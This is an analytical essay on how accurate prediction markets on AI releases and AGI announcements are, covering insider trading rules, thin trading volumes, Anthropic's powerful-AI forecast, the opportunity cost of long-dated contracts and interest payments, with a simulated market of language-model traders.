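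Insiders could even reduce accuracy in the long run. Dubach argues that ordinary traders will leave if they keep losing to insiders, and that the professionals who offer both Yes and No will then widen the gap between the two prices. Bartlett and O'Hara found little sign of this on Kalshi. The gap was only slightly wider in single-name markets than in broad ones. Traders who left standing offers made 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets, against 0.82 cents in broad markets, because they won more from optimists than they lost to insiders.

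Insiders also miss a lot, or at least fail to move the price enough. One day before the first public reports, Polymarket prices correctly predicted only 56% of the 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that Fan and colleagues studied. They got all 51 central-bank decisions in the comparison group right. Traders know the dates of those decisions and can study what the bankers have said, so public information can produce high short-range accuracy too.

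A market with a few very successful traders does not necessarily depend on leaks. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* cites researchers who found that about 3% of Polymarket accounts profit persistently and account for most of the movement of prices toward the truth. An employee of one company would normally have inside information relevant to only a few markets. Traders who keep winning over a long period are more likely to have skill or a research method, although a well-connected person could have many sources.

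The third premise is therefore plausible for contracts on release dates, rankings and company statements, where a few people know the answer early. It is weaker for questions about the best score any company will reach by the end of the year. An employee may know one company's latest results in the last few weeks before the deadline, but not what its competitors will achieve in ten months. Nobody has measured how much of the accuracy in either group comes from leaks. A useful study would compare the two groups at the same horizons, using prices from well before any company could have settled its plans.

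### The exchanges' rules

According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket and Kalshi have in the past courted people with inside information and described their bets as a useful "signal". This makes sense if the only goal is an accurate price, because a ban removes some of the people who know the answer.

Kalshi's rulebook nevertheless bars anyone with access to nonpublic information about a contract's subject from trading it. The rule dates from the exchange's early years, but Bartlett and O'Hara note that Kalshi added a surveillance and enforcement system only in February 2026. Polymarket and its American exchange, Polymarket US, mostly follow a narrower rule from securities law that forbids trading on information misused in breach of a duty. The fraternity members who bet on Bezos would probably have broken only Kalshi's rule, while an OpenAI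 employee who bets on a secret launch date would break both.

Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026) describes the measures against insider trading that both exchanges published in March 2026, though Kalshi's were for politics and sports. In June, Kalshi introduced a risk score for markets especially vulnerable to insider trading or manipulation. Traders in markets with certain scores must now disclose where they work, and anyone can report suspicious trading on any market. Reuters' *Prediction market Kalshi bets on compliance to address insider trading concerns* (2026) says the measures followed recommendations from an independent committee.

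Kalshi opened more than 150 insider-trading investigations in the first quarter of 2026 and blocked over 100 potential insider trades, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Reports 150+ Insider-Trading Investigations in Q1*. It also referred at least 20 cases to law enforcement. These figures cover all subjects, so they don't show how many of the traders worked at AI companies.

The new rules could help show how much of the accuracy came from leaks. If leaks were important, then after Kalshi started checking employers, prices in the final days before an AI release should have become less accurate, while prices on questions without insiders should have stayed about as accurate as before. If accuracy hardly changed, either leaks contributed little or insiders got around the checks, for example by trading through friends or on another exchange.

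### Do AI companies' employees know more about AGI too?

Someone defending AGI prices might reply that inside information also helps at long range. Staff at the leading companies use models the public has not seen, know how much computing power their employer plans to buy and hear about research years before it becomes a product. If this gives them a better idea of when AGI will arrive, their advantage would shrink with distance but not disappear.

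Anthropic has made one of the few forecasts that can test this. In March 2025, in recommendations to the White House's science office, the company said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could work on its own for days or weeks. A company could run millions of copies at once, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

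It is less clear how confident Anthropic was. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, compared several versions of the forecast. Anthropic's blog post used the words "we expect", but its submission to the government said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its author settled on about 50% as a reasonable reading of what Anthropic meant, while the author's own estimate was about 6%.

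The 6% estimate came mostly from public trends. METR's data implied that by the end of 2026, the best models would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 16 hours, and an 80% chance on three-hour tasks. Tasks inside a real company are usually messier than METR's, and powerful AI would also have to do almost all AI research without human help. The author thought this required a breakthrough well above the trend, and that even full automation of engineering might come a year or more before powerful AI.

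To make the forecast easier to check, Redwood Research worked backward from powerful AI in March 2027 to what should happen in 2026. On this path, AI would make research engineers almost three times as productive by June and about five times as productive by September, and would do essentially all of their work by December. The author's own median forecast for December was a speedup of about 1.75 times, with AI usually succeeding at tasks that take an engineer nearly a day.

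As of early December 2026, the forecast has not come true, but it is not clearly wrong either. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, but it has not taken over all of the engineering, so progress appears to be behind schedule for March 2027. Progress is still ahead of the trend that supported the 6% estimate. In May, METR measured a model's time horizon at 80% success as just over three hours, more than seven months earlier than the trend implied. AI has since proved famous open theorems, and proving unsolved theorems was one of the examples in Amodei's description. Redwood Research proposed calling the forecast clearly false if AI obviously lacks the required abilities at the start of July 2027.

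If the forecast fails, that will be only weak evidence against the idea that insiders know more. Assuming Anthropic's probability is 50% and Redwood Research's is 6%, the chance of failure is 50% on Anthropic's view and 94% on Redwood Research's. A failure would therefore shift the odds toward Redwood Research by a factor of 94/50, or about 1.9, while powerful AI arriving on time would shift them toward Anthropic by a factor of 50/6, or about 8.

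Inside information seems to have helped less with a shorter forecast. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research concluded that this hadn't come true, although the answer depends somewhat on which code one counts. Amodei had inside information from a company that makes coding models and was forecasting only half a year ahead. If that didn't prevent an error about how quickly people would use the technology, it probably wouldn't help much with a five-year forecast.

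People inside the companies also disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, unlike people who know a launch date. The Redwood Research analysis reports that its author knew of no one at Anthropic, apart from Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark, who expected it so soon. At OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki described automated AI research by March 2028 as an internal goal and warned that the company might be "quite wrong" about the date. Access to unreleased models may well improve an AGI forecast, but much uncertainty evidently remains.

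Even if insiders can forecast AGI better than others, their knowledge would not easily affect the price of an AGI contract. Kalshi's rules bar employees who hold relevant secrets from trading, and OpenAI forbids its staff to use confidential information for personal gain on prediction markets. Traders mostly see public statements, such as Anthropic's forecast, and have to guess how much of the confidence comes from private evidence and how much from a wish to attract investors or influence policy.

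The contracts on company announcements are a partial exception. As each deadline on the OpenAI ladder approaches, a few employees will know whether the company plans to announce that it has achieved AGI. If they or their friends trade on this, the contract's price could become very accurate in its last weeks.

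## Who sets the price of an AGI contract?

The first premise of the argument against carry-over is that most of the traders who keep one-year AI prices accurate don't trade long-dated AGI contracts. How much this matters depends on how much money is in the AGI contracts and whether a few well-informed people can get a price right.

### Prices and volumes

Around the end of 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket prices implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI during 2026, according to The Information. Manifold's play-money traders thought AGI was about as likely to arrive before 2036 as after. In April 2026, Solflare showed Kalshi's contracts on an OpenAI announcement at 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. Contracts on an announcement by any company were priced higher, as they should be, since an announcement by OpenAI would count for both. PredictMarketCap's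 *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) lists them at 57% for before 2030 and 62% for before 2031, as of 28 March. All these prices predate OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" in September, which may have moved the markets a good deal.

At least one of these prices is based on little trading. By mid-June 2026, Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 had attracted 504 traders and $78,000 in trades, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. Traders had put $225,000 into whether GPT-5.6 would be out by 15 June, and $1.82 million, 23 times the AGI contract's total, into whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of June. A market on the best AI at the end of 2026 had reached $3.6 million by May, according to Prediction Hunt's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*. Polymarket's *What will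 Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* drew $319,365 in its first 11 weeks.

Volume is a crude measure, though. Burch (2026) points out in *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?* that Kalshi counts each contract at its $1 face value while Polymarket counts the price paid, so 100 Yes contracts bought at 12 cents add $100 to Kalshi's volume but $12 to Polymarket's. Burch also cites a Columbia University estimate that about a quarter of Polymarket's past volume was wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy. Some of the money in popular markets is also on outcomes that traders consider nearly certain. For example, traders had put $634,000 into whether Alibaba would have the best model at the end of June, with No at about 100%.

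The AGI contract was not unusually small for a serious question. Asterisk found a median volume of $82,000 for markets on risks such as wars and bank failures. A distant deadline can't explain the gap with the model markets, because in June the AGI contract had only six months left. People will evidently bet on remote events if the subject amuses them. Judging by the figures in *kalshi scraper*, about 116,000 contracts seem to have traded in Kalshi's market on Elon Musk visiting Mars before August 2099. At around 11 cents each, though, the Yes sides would have cost only about $13,000. Tying up money for years may still keep larger sums away.

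### How a few traders can get a price right

A few well-informed traders can set a contract's price. Suppose most traders think a contract is worth 45 cents, but one has good reason to think it is worth 30. As long as others will pay more than 30 cents for Yes, this trader expects to profit by selling to them. With enough money, the trader can keep selling until the price falls to 30, so the majority's opinion hardly affects it.

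*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that 86% of the traders in Kalshi's markets on the 2024 US election were male and half were under 30, so they were not representative of the electorate. Where traders lived was associated with which side they bet on, but the association weakened among people who traded more and vanished among those with more than 100 trades. These heavy traders accounted for most of the volume and were mainly responsible for moving prices. The study found that traders' politics did not bias the prices.

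The same study includes a market where this correction was harder. In 2016, PredictIt, a small exchange for political bets, limited each trader to $850 per contract, and positions there followed traders' registered party more closely. A trader who thinks a 45-cent contract is worth 30 cents can buy No for 55 cents and expect to make 15 cents on each contract. With $850, the trader can buy about 1,545 contracts, for an expected profit of at most about $230. PredictIt also capped the number of traders in each market, as Burch notes, so more skilled traders could not always join to correct the price.

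Polymarket has no such limit on AGI contracts, but a shortage of traders can have the same effect. Someone with $100,000 and an excellent forecast can't make much if other people are offering only a few thousand dollars' worth of contracts.

Skill also seems to be scarce on Polymarket, where a small minority of accounts does most of the work of making prices accurate. Fan and colleagues cite research in which the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits, although some of them were presumably lucky or rich. If a few people do most of the correcting, they have to choose among thousands of markets and have little reason to pick one where they can win only a few hundred dollars.

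Asterisk found that higher trading volume went with greater accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of its sample, but found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. One explanation it suggests is that high-volume markets are often on entertaining topics that attract less informed traders. AGI contracts belong to the longer group, so their low volume is a reason for concern, but Asterisk measured accuracy no more than 90 days before markets settled.

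Its most striking example of a failure in a small market comes from 2021, Kalshi's first year, when the exchange ran weekly Covid-19 markets that averaged about $8,000 in volume. One asked whether Germany would exceed 35,000 cases in a week in late December. A week before the Omicron variant hit, it was trading at 3%, and it resolved Yes. A busier market might have missed Omicron too, so the example doesn't prove that low volume was to blame.

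### What it costs to move an AGI price

Struct's list of the latest trades in Polymarket's OpenAI contract shows the trades that set the price over about six days in June 2026. Matching the two sides of each trade by size gives 11 trades totaling about 329 contracts, which could pay out at most $329. The largest trade was for 118 contracts.

Every trade involved one of two accounts. One was selling Yes at 13 cents and the other was selling No at 88, which amounts to buying Yes at 12. The market's estimate of 12% to 13% therefore came from two people's offers, or one person's if the same trader controlled both accounts.

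Other people could have moved the price by trading against them. Anyone who thought the chance was 30% could have bought Yes at 13 cents. Nobody bought much, which is some evidence that the price seemed reasonable to those who looked at it. But a price can also stay still because hardly anyone is looking. A one-cent spread usually suggests a busy market, but this one plainly wasn't busy.

Struct put the contract's liquidity at $9,139. If this is the value of all the standing offers, someone could have bought every Yes contract on offer, at any price, for less than that. Raising the price from 13 to 23 cents would have required buying only the offers in between. Struct doesn't list the offers by price, but suppose a third of the money, about $3,000, was in that range and the contracts were spread evenly across it. The buyer would have paid 18 cents on average and received about 16,700 contracts.

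The true cost is lower because the buyer keeps the contracts. If each is worth 13 cents, the expected loss is 5 cents per contract, or about $830 in total. A company that wanted to look close to AGI, or a critic who wanted to make a point about hype, could nearly double the published probability for that sum, at least until other people responded.

The buyer's $830 loss is all that better-informed traders could expect to gain between them by selling at the inflated prices. That is decent pay for an hour spent checking whether any news explains the jump, but not for weeks of research on OpenAI's plans. Smaller pricing errors are worth even less. A trader who could sell 2,000 contracts for 3 cents too much each would expect to make $60 before fees.

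Attempts to push a price can improve its accuracy, because they give informed traders someone to profit from. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of markets on Manifold, cites research that supports this, but adds that a distortion can survive if few informed traders oppose it. The study itself finds that traders overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. If OpenAI announced AGI, it would also be claiming to have achieved its own goal. It is unknown whether traders overestimate companies as much as they do individuals, but a thin market could easily leave such a bias uncorrected.

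### A ladder in the wrong order

On 28 March 2026, prices on Kalshi's ladder of contracts for an AGI announcement by any company implied a 51% chance of one before April 2028 and a 48% chance of one before July 2028. These can't both be right, because any announcement made before April is also made before July.

In principle, a trader can make a guaranteed profit from this by buying Yes on the July contract for 48 cents and No on the April contract for 49, or 97 cents in total. If a company announces AGI before April, the July Yes pays $1. If nobody has announced it by July, the April No pays $1. If the announcement comes between the two dates, both pay $1. The trader therefore gets at least $1 in every case, for a profit of at least 3 cents.

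Fees alone could cancel this profit. Burch gives Kalshi's highest fee as about 1.75 cents per contract, charged when the price is near 50 cents. A trader who accepted the standing offers on both contracts would pay about 3.5 cents in fees, and would lose half a cent unless the announcement came between April and July. Traders who post their own offers pay less, but they might fill only one half of the trade. Even without fees, the guaranteed return would be about 3% over as long as two years.

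The 3 cents may never have been available. Kalshi's percentages reflect the last trade, which in a quiet market may be weeks old. If the April contract had last traded at 51 cents in February and buyers had since lowered their offers to 45, the page would still show 51%, but No would now cost 55 cents instead of 49. The two contracts would then cost at least $1.03 together. PredictMarketCap gives only one number per contract, so we can't tell which explanation is correct. Either way, anyone quoting these prices as probabilities should allow for an error of at least a few points.

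The later part of the same ladder has a stranger feature that no riskless trade could fix. The price rises from 48% for July 2028 to 56% for January 2029, then by only one point during 2029 and five points during 2030. Taken literally, this means that if no company has announced AGI by the start of 2029, there is about a 2% chance that one will do so that year and, if none does, about a 12% chance the year after. It is hard to think of a reason for this difference. Probably, different people traded the rungs at different times and nobody compared them. Someone interested only in whether AGI will arrive "around 2030" could ignore the problem, but the ladder is a poor guide to which year is most likely.

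Kalshi's OpenAI ladder looked more sensible in April. It implied an 11% chance of an announcement during 2027 and an 18% chance over the next two years, or about 9% a year. Its prices were also close to Polymarket's. A contract on a 2026 announcement cost 15 cents on Kalshi in April and 12 to 13 cents on Polymarket in June.

### What is known about the traders

Demographic studies provide little evidence about whether the people trading AGI contracts know much about AI. The 86% figure for men on Kalshi comes from election markets, and Burch cites a study that puts men at 90% of prediction market users. The election study suggests that such imbalances needn't matter as long as the heaviest traders bet for profit.

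There appears to be no comparable profile of the people who answer AGI questions on Manifold or Metaculus. About 1,700 people have answered the Metaculus question on weakly general AI, over three times the number of traders in Polymarket's 2026 OpenAI contract. Metaculus also shows its AGI questions to the same users who forecast benchmarks, so AGI and benchmark forecasters probably overlap more there than on the exchanges. But most of those 1,700 people could have answered only once, out of curiosity.

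Nobody seems to have published a study that follows individual traders from model-release markets to AGI contracts, so the first premise remains untested. Testing it on Polymarket would be fairly easy because a public blockchain records every trade. A researcher could list the accounts that have made steady profits on model releases and rankings, then count how many have traded the OpenAI contract and on which side. If the two accounts that set the price in June both had long histories of winning bets on AI, the low volume would matter much less.

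Turnover in the AGI contract doesn't suggest growing interest from professionals. The 2025 version drew 1,000 traders and $358,000 in volume over its whole life, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. Halfway through the year, the 2026 version had about half as many traders and less than a quarter of the volume. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2025 total includes uninformative trades made when the answer was obvious. In one of them, a trader sold 1,750 No contracts at 99.9 cents each, which added about $1,750 to the volume.

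AI forecasting systems may soon make skilled traders less scarce. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described a startup founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and its author believed the story. If a program can research a question for a few dollars, correcting a price is worthwhile even when the prize is $60, so small markets could improve a lot. However, a system that earned its money on questions that resolve within days has shown only short-range skill.

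### Copying public forecasts

Someone defending AGI prices can reply that a thin market doesn't need its own experts. Metaculus publishes its AGI forecasts for free, and many researchers have published their own. A trader who sees a contract priced far out of line with these forecasts can correct it in a few minutes, and a potential profit of a few hundred dollars is more than enough reason to do so. Traders who have already studied AI for the larger markets on AI models can also apply what they know to an AGI contract with little extra work.

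The prices are compatible with some copying. Metaculus's median of November 2030 for the full AGI question means a 50% chance by then. In March, Kalshi's price for an announcement by any company before 2031 was 62%. A trader could easily arrive at such a number by starting from the Metaculus forecast and adding something for companies that might announce AGI too early, but a trader who had never heard of Metaculus could easily arrive at it too.

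Deciding how much to add is the difficult part, and Metaculus forecasts don't help with it. Copying works best when two questions are nearly identical, as with the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on OpenAI. A copied price is also only as good as its source. If Kalshi's traders take their view from Metaculus, a reader who sees the two agree has learned about only one forecast.

The other reply is that the points-based platforms avoid the problem, because their users need neither capital nor anyone to bet against. Play money can work well too. *Crowds Believe in You* describes Manifold's markets as well calibrated and cites a study in which play-money markets predicted sports about as well as real-money ones. In another study, however, real money improved accuracy on other kinds of events.

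Metaculus has no way for one well-informed person to outvote the rest. If 100 of 1,700 forecasters have studied a question closely and the other 1,600 have guessed, the median will be close to the typical guess. In a busy market, the 100 could bet until the price matched their view. *Crowds Believe in You* cites one large forecasting tournament in which market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the forecasters' judgments. Metaculus's second combined forecast, which favors people with good records, can make up some of the difference. For AGI, though, those records have to come from other questions, most of which cover much shorter periods.

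## How does tying up money for years change the price?

Someone who buys a contract on AGI arriving before 2031 may wait four years for its one-dollar payout. The same money could meanwhile earn a return in bonds or shares. That lost return is the opportunity cost of the position, and it grows with every year of waiting, while the gain from correcting a wrong price stays the same. According to the second premise of the argument against carry-over, traders therefore leave long-dated prices wrong. How wrong these prices can get depends on the length of the wait, what traders can earn elsewhere and whether the exchange pays interest.

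### The no-trade band

Suppose a trader thinks a contract has a probability *q* of paying $1 after *T* years, and could earn a yearly return *r* elsewhere. A dollar that arrives in *T* years is worth 1/(1 + *r*)^*T* today, so Yes is worth buying only at a price below *q*/(1 + *r*)^*T*. Buying No costs $1 minus the price of Yes and pays $1 with probability 1 − *q*, so it is worthwhile only if the price of Yes is above 1 − (1 − *q*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*. The range between these two prices is the no-trade band, where the trader does better by staying out.

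If *q* is 30% and *r* is 5%, the band runs from 28.6 to 33.3 cents for a one-year contract and from 18.4 to 57.0 cents for a ten-year one. The ten-year contract could trade at 55 cents, nearly twice the trader's 30% estimate, and the trader would still prefer bonds to betting against it.

A 5% return is currently realistic. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was back above 5% on 1 December 2026 (Once, 2026, *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%*). Three days later it was 5.05%, and the two-year yield was 4.83% (方, 2026, *美國11月就業爆冷減少6千人 公債殖利率週五全面走低*).

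The width of the band is 1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*, whatever probability the trader assigns. The known cash contracts on AGI run to about the start of 2031, roughly four years away, so at an annual rate of 5% the band is about 18 cents wide. For a trader who assigns a probability of 30%, it runs from 24.7 to 42.4 cents.

Page and Clemen (2013) derived an equivalent band in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* for traders who are risk-neutral (they care only about their expected gain) and hold every contract until it resolves. A cautious trader would want a better price than the formula gives, and someone who enjoys betting might accept a worse one.

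The formula also assumes that both sides wait equally long. If an exchange settles an AGI contract as soon as a company makes the announcement, successful Yes buyers collect early, while No buyers always wait for the deadline. If any announcement would come after two years on average, the trader who believes the probability is 30% would pay up to 27.2 cents for Yes instead of 24.7, but would pay no more for No than before.

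If a contract takes long enough to settle, no price can attract both sides. A Yes buyer and a No buyer put up $1 between them, and even if each is certain of winning, they expect only $2 in total. In bonds paying 5%, that $1 would grow to $2 in a little over 14 years, so on a longer contract at least one of them would expect to do better in bonds. Kalshi's contract on Elon Musk visiting Mars has more than 70 years to run and has traded anyway. Its buyers presumably plan to sell early, are betting for fun or haven't compared the return with that on bonds.

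### Why low prices drift up and high prices drift down

For the trader who believes the probability is 30%, the ten-year band extends 27 cents above 30 cents but only about 12 cents below it. This is because No costs more than Yes on a cheap contract, so buying No ties up more money.

In *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012), Werner Antweiler showed that the opportunity cost of tying up money for years both keeps traders away and biases the price, because the two sides have different amounts of money at risk. Antweiler, a professor at the University of British Columbia, ran a Canadian prediction market for over two decades, according to UBC News' *Why Canada shouldn't embrace prediction markets* (2026).

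Suppose a contract is worth 20 cents. If it trades 2 cents too low, a Yes buyer pays 18 cents and expects to gain 2, a return of 11%. If it trades 2 cents too high, a No buyer pays 78 cents for the same expected gain, a return of 2.6%. Underpricing therefore attracts more traders than overpricing, so Yes and No buyers balance only when the price is somewhat above the average belief. Above 50 cents, Yes costs more than No, so the price settles too low. This shift toward 50 cents grows with the time until the contract pays out.

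Antweiler modeled this by making each trader's demand depend on the gap between their own odds and the market's. The formula, which Maresca (2026) sets out in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, subtracts the width of the no-trade band from a winner's profit. On a four-year contract at 20 cents, the profit falls from 80 cents to about 62 for a winning Yes and from 20 cents to about 2 for a winning No, so traders have hardly any reason to bet against the event.

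If an AGI contract has four years to run and pays no interest, then at 20 cents only people who put the chance above 24% have reason to buy Yes, and only people who put it below 3% have reason to buy No. The price could therefore stay at 20 cents even if most well-informed traders thought the chance was 5%. At 70 cents, anyone who puts the chance between about 64% and 85% stays out. This is a reason to suspect that the 20-cent price is too high and the 70-cent price is too low. At 50 cents, Yes and No cost the same, so tying up money doesn't push the price either way, although the range of estimates that keeps people out is just as wide.

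How far the wait moves the price depends on how traders' beliefs are spread. Suppose they range from 0 to 40%, with 20% the most common and fewer traders toward either end, and that everyone has the same budget and stakes all of it. If the contract resolved at once, Page and Clemen's equations would give a price of 25.7 cents, which is above 20 because of the budget effect that Manski described. A four-year wait at 5% raises the price only to 27.2 cents, but just 22% of traders still take part, with 6% buying Yes and 16% buying No. If beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 40%, the wait would still make traders drop out, but it wouldn't change the price.

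A long wait can therefore drive moderate traders out of the market while barely changing the price. In this example, only the traders with the most extreme opinions on each side remain, and they happen to balance. If one of these groups were badly wrong, the moderates who might have corrected the error would have their money in bonds instead.

### A bet against the return of Christ

In 2025, Polymarket ran a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Traders bet over $100,000 in the first three days, and the price reached 5% before settling near 3%. Hardly any Polymarket traders can have thought the chance was really 3%.

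The no-trade band explains most of this. Someone certain that the answer was No could buy No for 97 cents and collect $1 at the end of the year. With about nine months to wait and Treasury bills paying 4% a year, the top of the band for someone who puts the probability at zero is 2.9 cents. At a price of 3%, then, even a complete skeptic would earn barely more from buying No than from holding Treasury bills, and so had almost no reason to push the price lower.

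It is harder to explain why anyone bought Yes. A few buyers may have been believers or jokers, and others may have thought Polymarket might resolve the question wrongly. A cleverer motive was to bet that other traders would run short of cash. People who had bought No might later want their money for a livelier market, such as the New York mayoral election, and sell No at a loss. That would push up the price of Yes, so its owners could sell at a profit even if the odds of a Second Coming had not changed.

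This had worked before, in the 2024 US presidential election. In late October, contracts on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky and Donald Trump winning Massachusetts each traded at around 0.3%. By election day both prices had risen to about 1.5%, as traders sold safe bets against these outcomes to fund other bets. Polymarket's rewards for posting offers probably also contributed to the Christ price, because traders in very cheap contracts earn the rewards only if they offer to buy as well as to sell.

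Traders put about $3.3 million into the Polymarket contract on Christ's return over the year, and betting No earned an annual gain of 5.5%, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). That is somewhat more than Treasury bills paid, but the extra percentage point or so may not have been worth the trouble of moving money into cryptocurrency and trusting Polymarket to keep it safe.

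The same arithmetic gives a rough floor for the prices of other long shots. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere and the market pays no interest, a contract on something impossible could trade at up to 2.4 cents with six months to run and almost 18 cents with four years to run. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI in 2026 cost 12 to 13 cents in June, so the wait can account for only a small part of that price. The same price on a contract for 2030 would be almost no evidence that anyone expected AGI, because the wait alone could account for it.

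### Selling before the deadline

Traders can shorten the wait by selling early. Suppose a contract on AGI before 2031 trades at 45 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 30. Buying No for 55 cents then has an expected gain of 27%, which over four years is 6.2% a year, only slightly better than bonds. If other traders come to agree within six months and the Yes price falls to 30 cents, the trader can sell No for 70 cents and make the same 27% in half a year.

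This is the best response to the band for anyone who expects traders to correct the price soon. AI news is frequent, and each new model or missed deadline on a ladder gives traders a reason to reconsider.

But the trader then depends on other people changing their minds, and whoever buys the contract next also has to wait. Suppose the Yes price merely follows the top of the no-trade band down as the deadline approaches. A trader who buys No at 57.6 cents with four years left can sell it for 66.7 cents with one year left, a return of 5% a year, the same as bonds.

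Quick resale also changes what the price reflects. A trader who plans to sell in March needs to forecast what others will think in March, which depends on product launches and headlines. People with good short-range records may well be good at this. Their trades would then connect the two kinds of market, but the long-dated price would reflect their forecasts of opinion in March instead of their forecasts of AGI.

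### Interest on open positions

An exchange can remove much of the problem by paying traders a return while their money is tied up. Antweiler proposed that the operator invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns that reflect how much risk each trader wants to take. The exchanges use a simpler version and pay interest on the value of open positions. Kalshi started paying 4.05% a year on cash and positions in October 2024, and Polymarket introduced a similar payment in September 2025. The broker Interactive Brokers pays 3.13% on the market value of its forecast contracts.

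Kalshi now pays 3.50% interest to eligible users in the United States whose cash and positions average at least $250 over the month. The rate moves with the Federal Reserve's. It was 3.25% early in 2026, and in September the Fed raised rates for the first time in three years, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high* (2026). The Fed's target range is 3.75% to 4%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Holds Target Range at 3.75% to 4% in 10-2 Vote* (2026), so Kalshi pays slightly less than the short-term rate. It also pays about 1.5 points less than ten-year bonds.

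Polymarket pays 4.00%, but only in eligible markets. Its March 2026 list of these covered American elections, the fates of several national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, but included no AGI market. The reply therefore applies to Kalshi's AGI ladders but, as far as is known, not to Polymarket's AGI contracts.

Interest on the contract narrows the band. If bonds pay 5% and the contract pays 3.5%, a trader gives up only about 1.45% a year by waiting, and the ten-year band for a 30% belief shrinks from 18.4–57.0 cents to about 26–39 cents. The table shows the band for the same belief in other cases, including that of a trader who would otherwise hold shares and expects them to return 10% a year, roughly the long-run average for large American companies.

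| Return elsewhere, and interest on the contract | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, no interest | 28.6–33.3¢ | 24.7–42.4¢ | 18.4–57.0¢ |
| 5%, with 3.5% interest | 29.6–31.0¢ | 28.3–33.9¢ | 26.0–39.4¢ |
| 10%, with 3.5% interest | 28.2–34.1¢ | 23.5–45.1¢ | 16.3–61.9¢ |

A trader who would otherwise hold bonds can now correct the price of a four-year Kalshi contract about as easily as that of a one-year contract that pays no interest. The second premise is therefore weak for Kalshi's AGI ladders, unless the traders who would correct the prices have much better uses for their money.

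Some traders can probably earn more elsewhere. A trader who reliably makes 30% a year on short-range contracts would expect a similar return from an AGI contract. If the contract pays 3.5% interest and resolves in four years, a trader who puts the chance of AGI at 30% would not trade at any price between 12 and 72 cents. The people with the best short-range records may therefore be the least willing to correct an AGI price. This effect is limited, because popular short-range markets can absorb only so much money at such returns, and a successful trader may have no better use for spare cash.

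Kalshi calculates interest on a position's current value, based on the last trade, so the payment is less reliable than a bond's. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price then drops to 25. The trader paid $500 but now earns interest on only $250. Someone who is right about AGI years before other traders agree could therefore earn very little interest while waiting. The figures in the table assume that the price moves to the trader's own estimate soon after the purchase. If it stays at the purchase price instead, the ten-year band with interest is a little wider, about 25 to 43 cents.

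Ed Kaim, the founder of a trading-software company, reports in Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem* that, about nine months before the next Super Bowl contracts ended, the Seattle Seahawks traded at 8.5% on Kalshi, which paid interest, and at 10.5% on Polymarket, which paid none on that market. For a trader who believed 8.5% was right and could earn Kaim's figure of 4.4% a year on Treasuries, betting against the Seahawks on Polymarket would have beaten Treasuries only at a price above 11.4%, so the higher price was not worth correcting.

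The gap is in the direction Antweiler predicted for a cheap contract. But it is only one pair of prices, and the markets differed in other ways. Kalshi's had 25 to 30 times the daily volume, possibly because of the interest or because Kalshi has more football fans.

Margin trading would be another way to tie up less money. A trader would put down part of the cost and owe the rest, so an 80-cent No might require only 20 cents in cash. In March 2026, a Kalshi affiliate obtained a license that moves it toward offering margin trading, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros* (2026), but Kalshi still needed approval from the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. A letter of 18 May from the U.S. Senate (2026) urged the commission to prohibit margin trading on event contracts, particularly for retail customers. Margin would help most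 on the expensive side of a contract, where the band is widest, but an exchange that lends to traders risks that those who lose can't repay it.

### Testing interest in a simulated market

Interest payments on real markets are too recent to show whether they make long-dated prices more accurate. Maresca therefore simulated 400 markets whose traders were copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Half the markets resolved after four days and half after two years. In half of each group, traders received interest on their positions.

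Each market had ten traders with $10,000 apiece. Five had instructions to tolerate high risk and five to tolerate medium risk. The traders didn't know the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%, but each saw the results of 200 random draws made with that probability. They traded for ten rounds. Afterward they could put leftover cash into a safe asset that paid 4% a year or a risky one with an expected return of 10%.

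Without interest, the average gap between the final price and the true probability was about 2.0 percentage points in the four-day markets and 2.8 in the two-year markets, so the longer wait added 0.72 points. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model had predicted about 6 points, and Page and Clemen's data from Intrade, a former exchange, had also suggested a much larger error. Paying interest removed about 83% of the added error.

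The wait had a far larger effect on how much money traders were willing to commit. At the end of trading, they held 75% of their wealth in contracts in the four-day markets but only 17% in the two-year markets. With interest, the two-year figure rose to 62%. The longer wait also widened the gap between the best offers to buy and sell from 1.3 to 2.7 cents, and interest narrowed it only to 2.3 cents.

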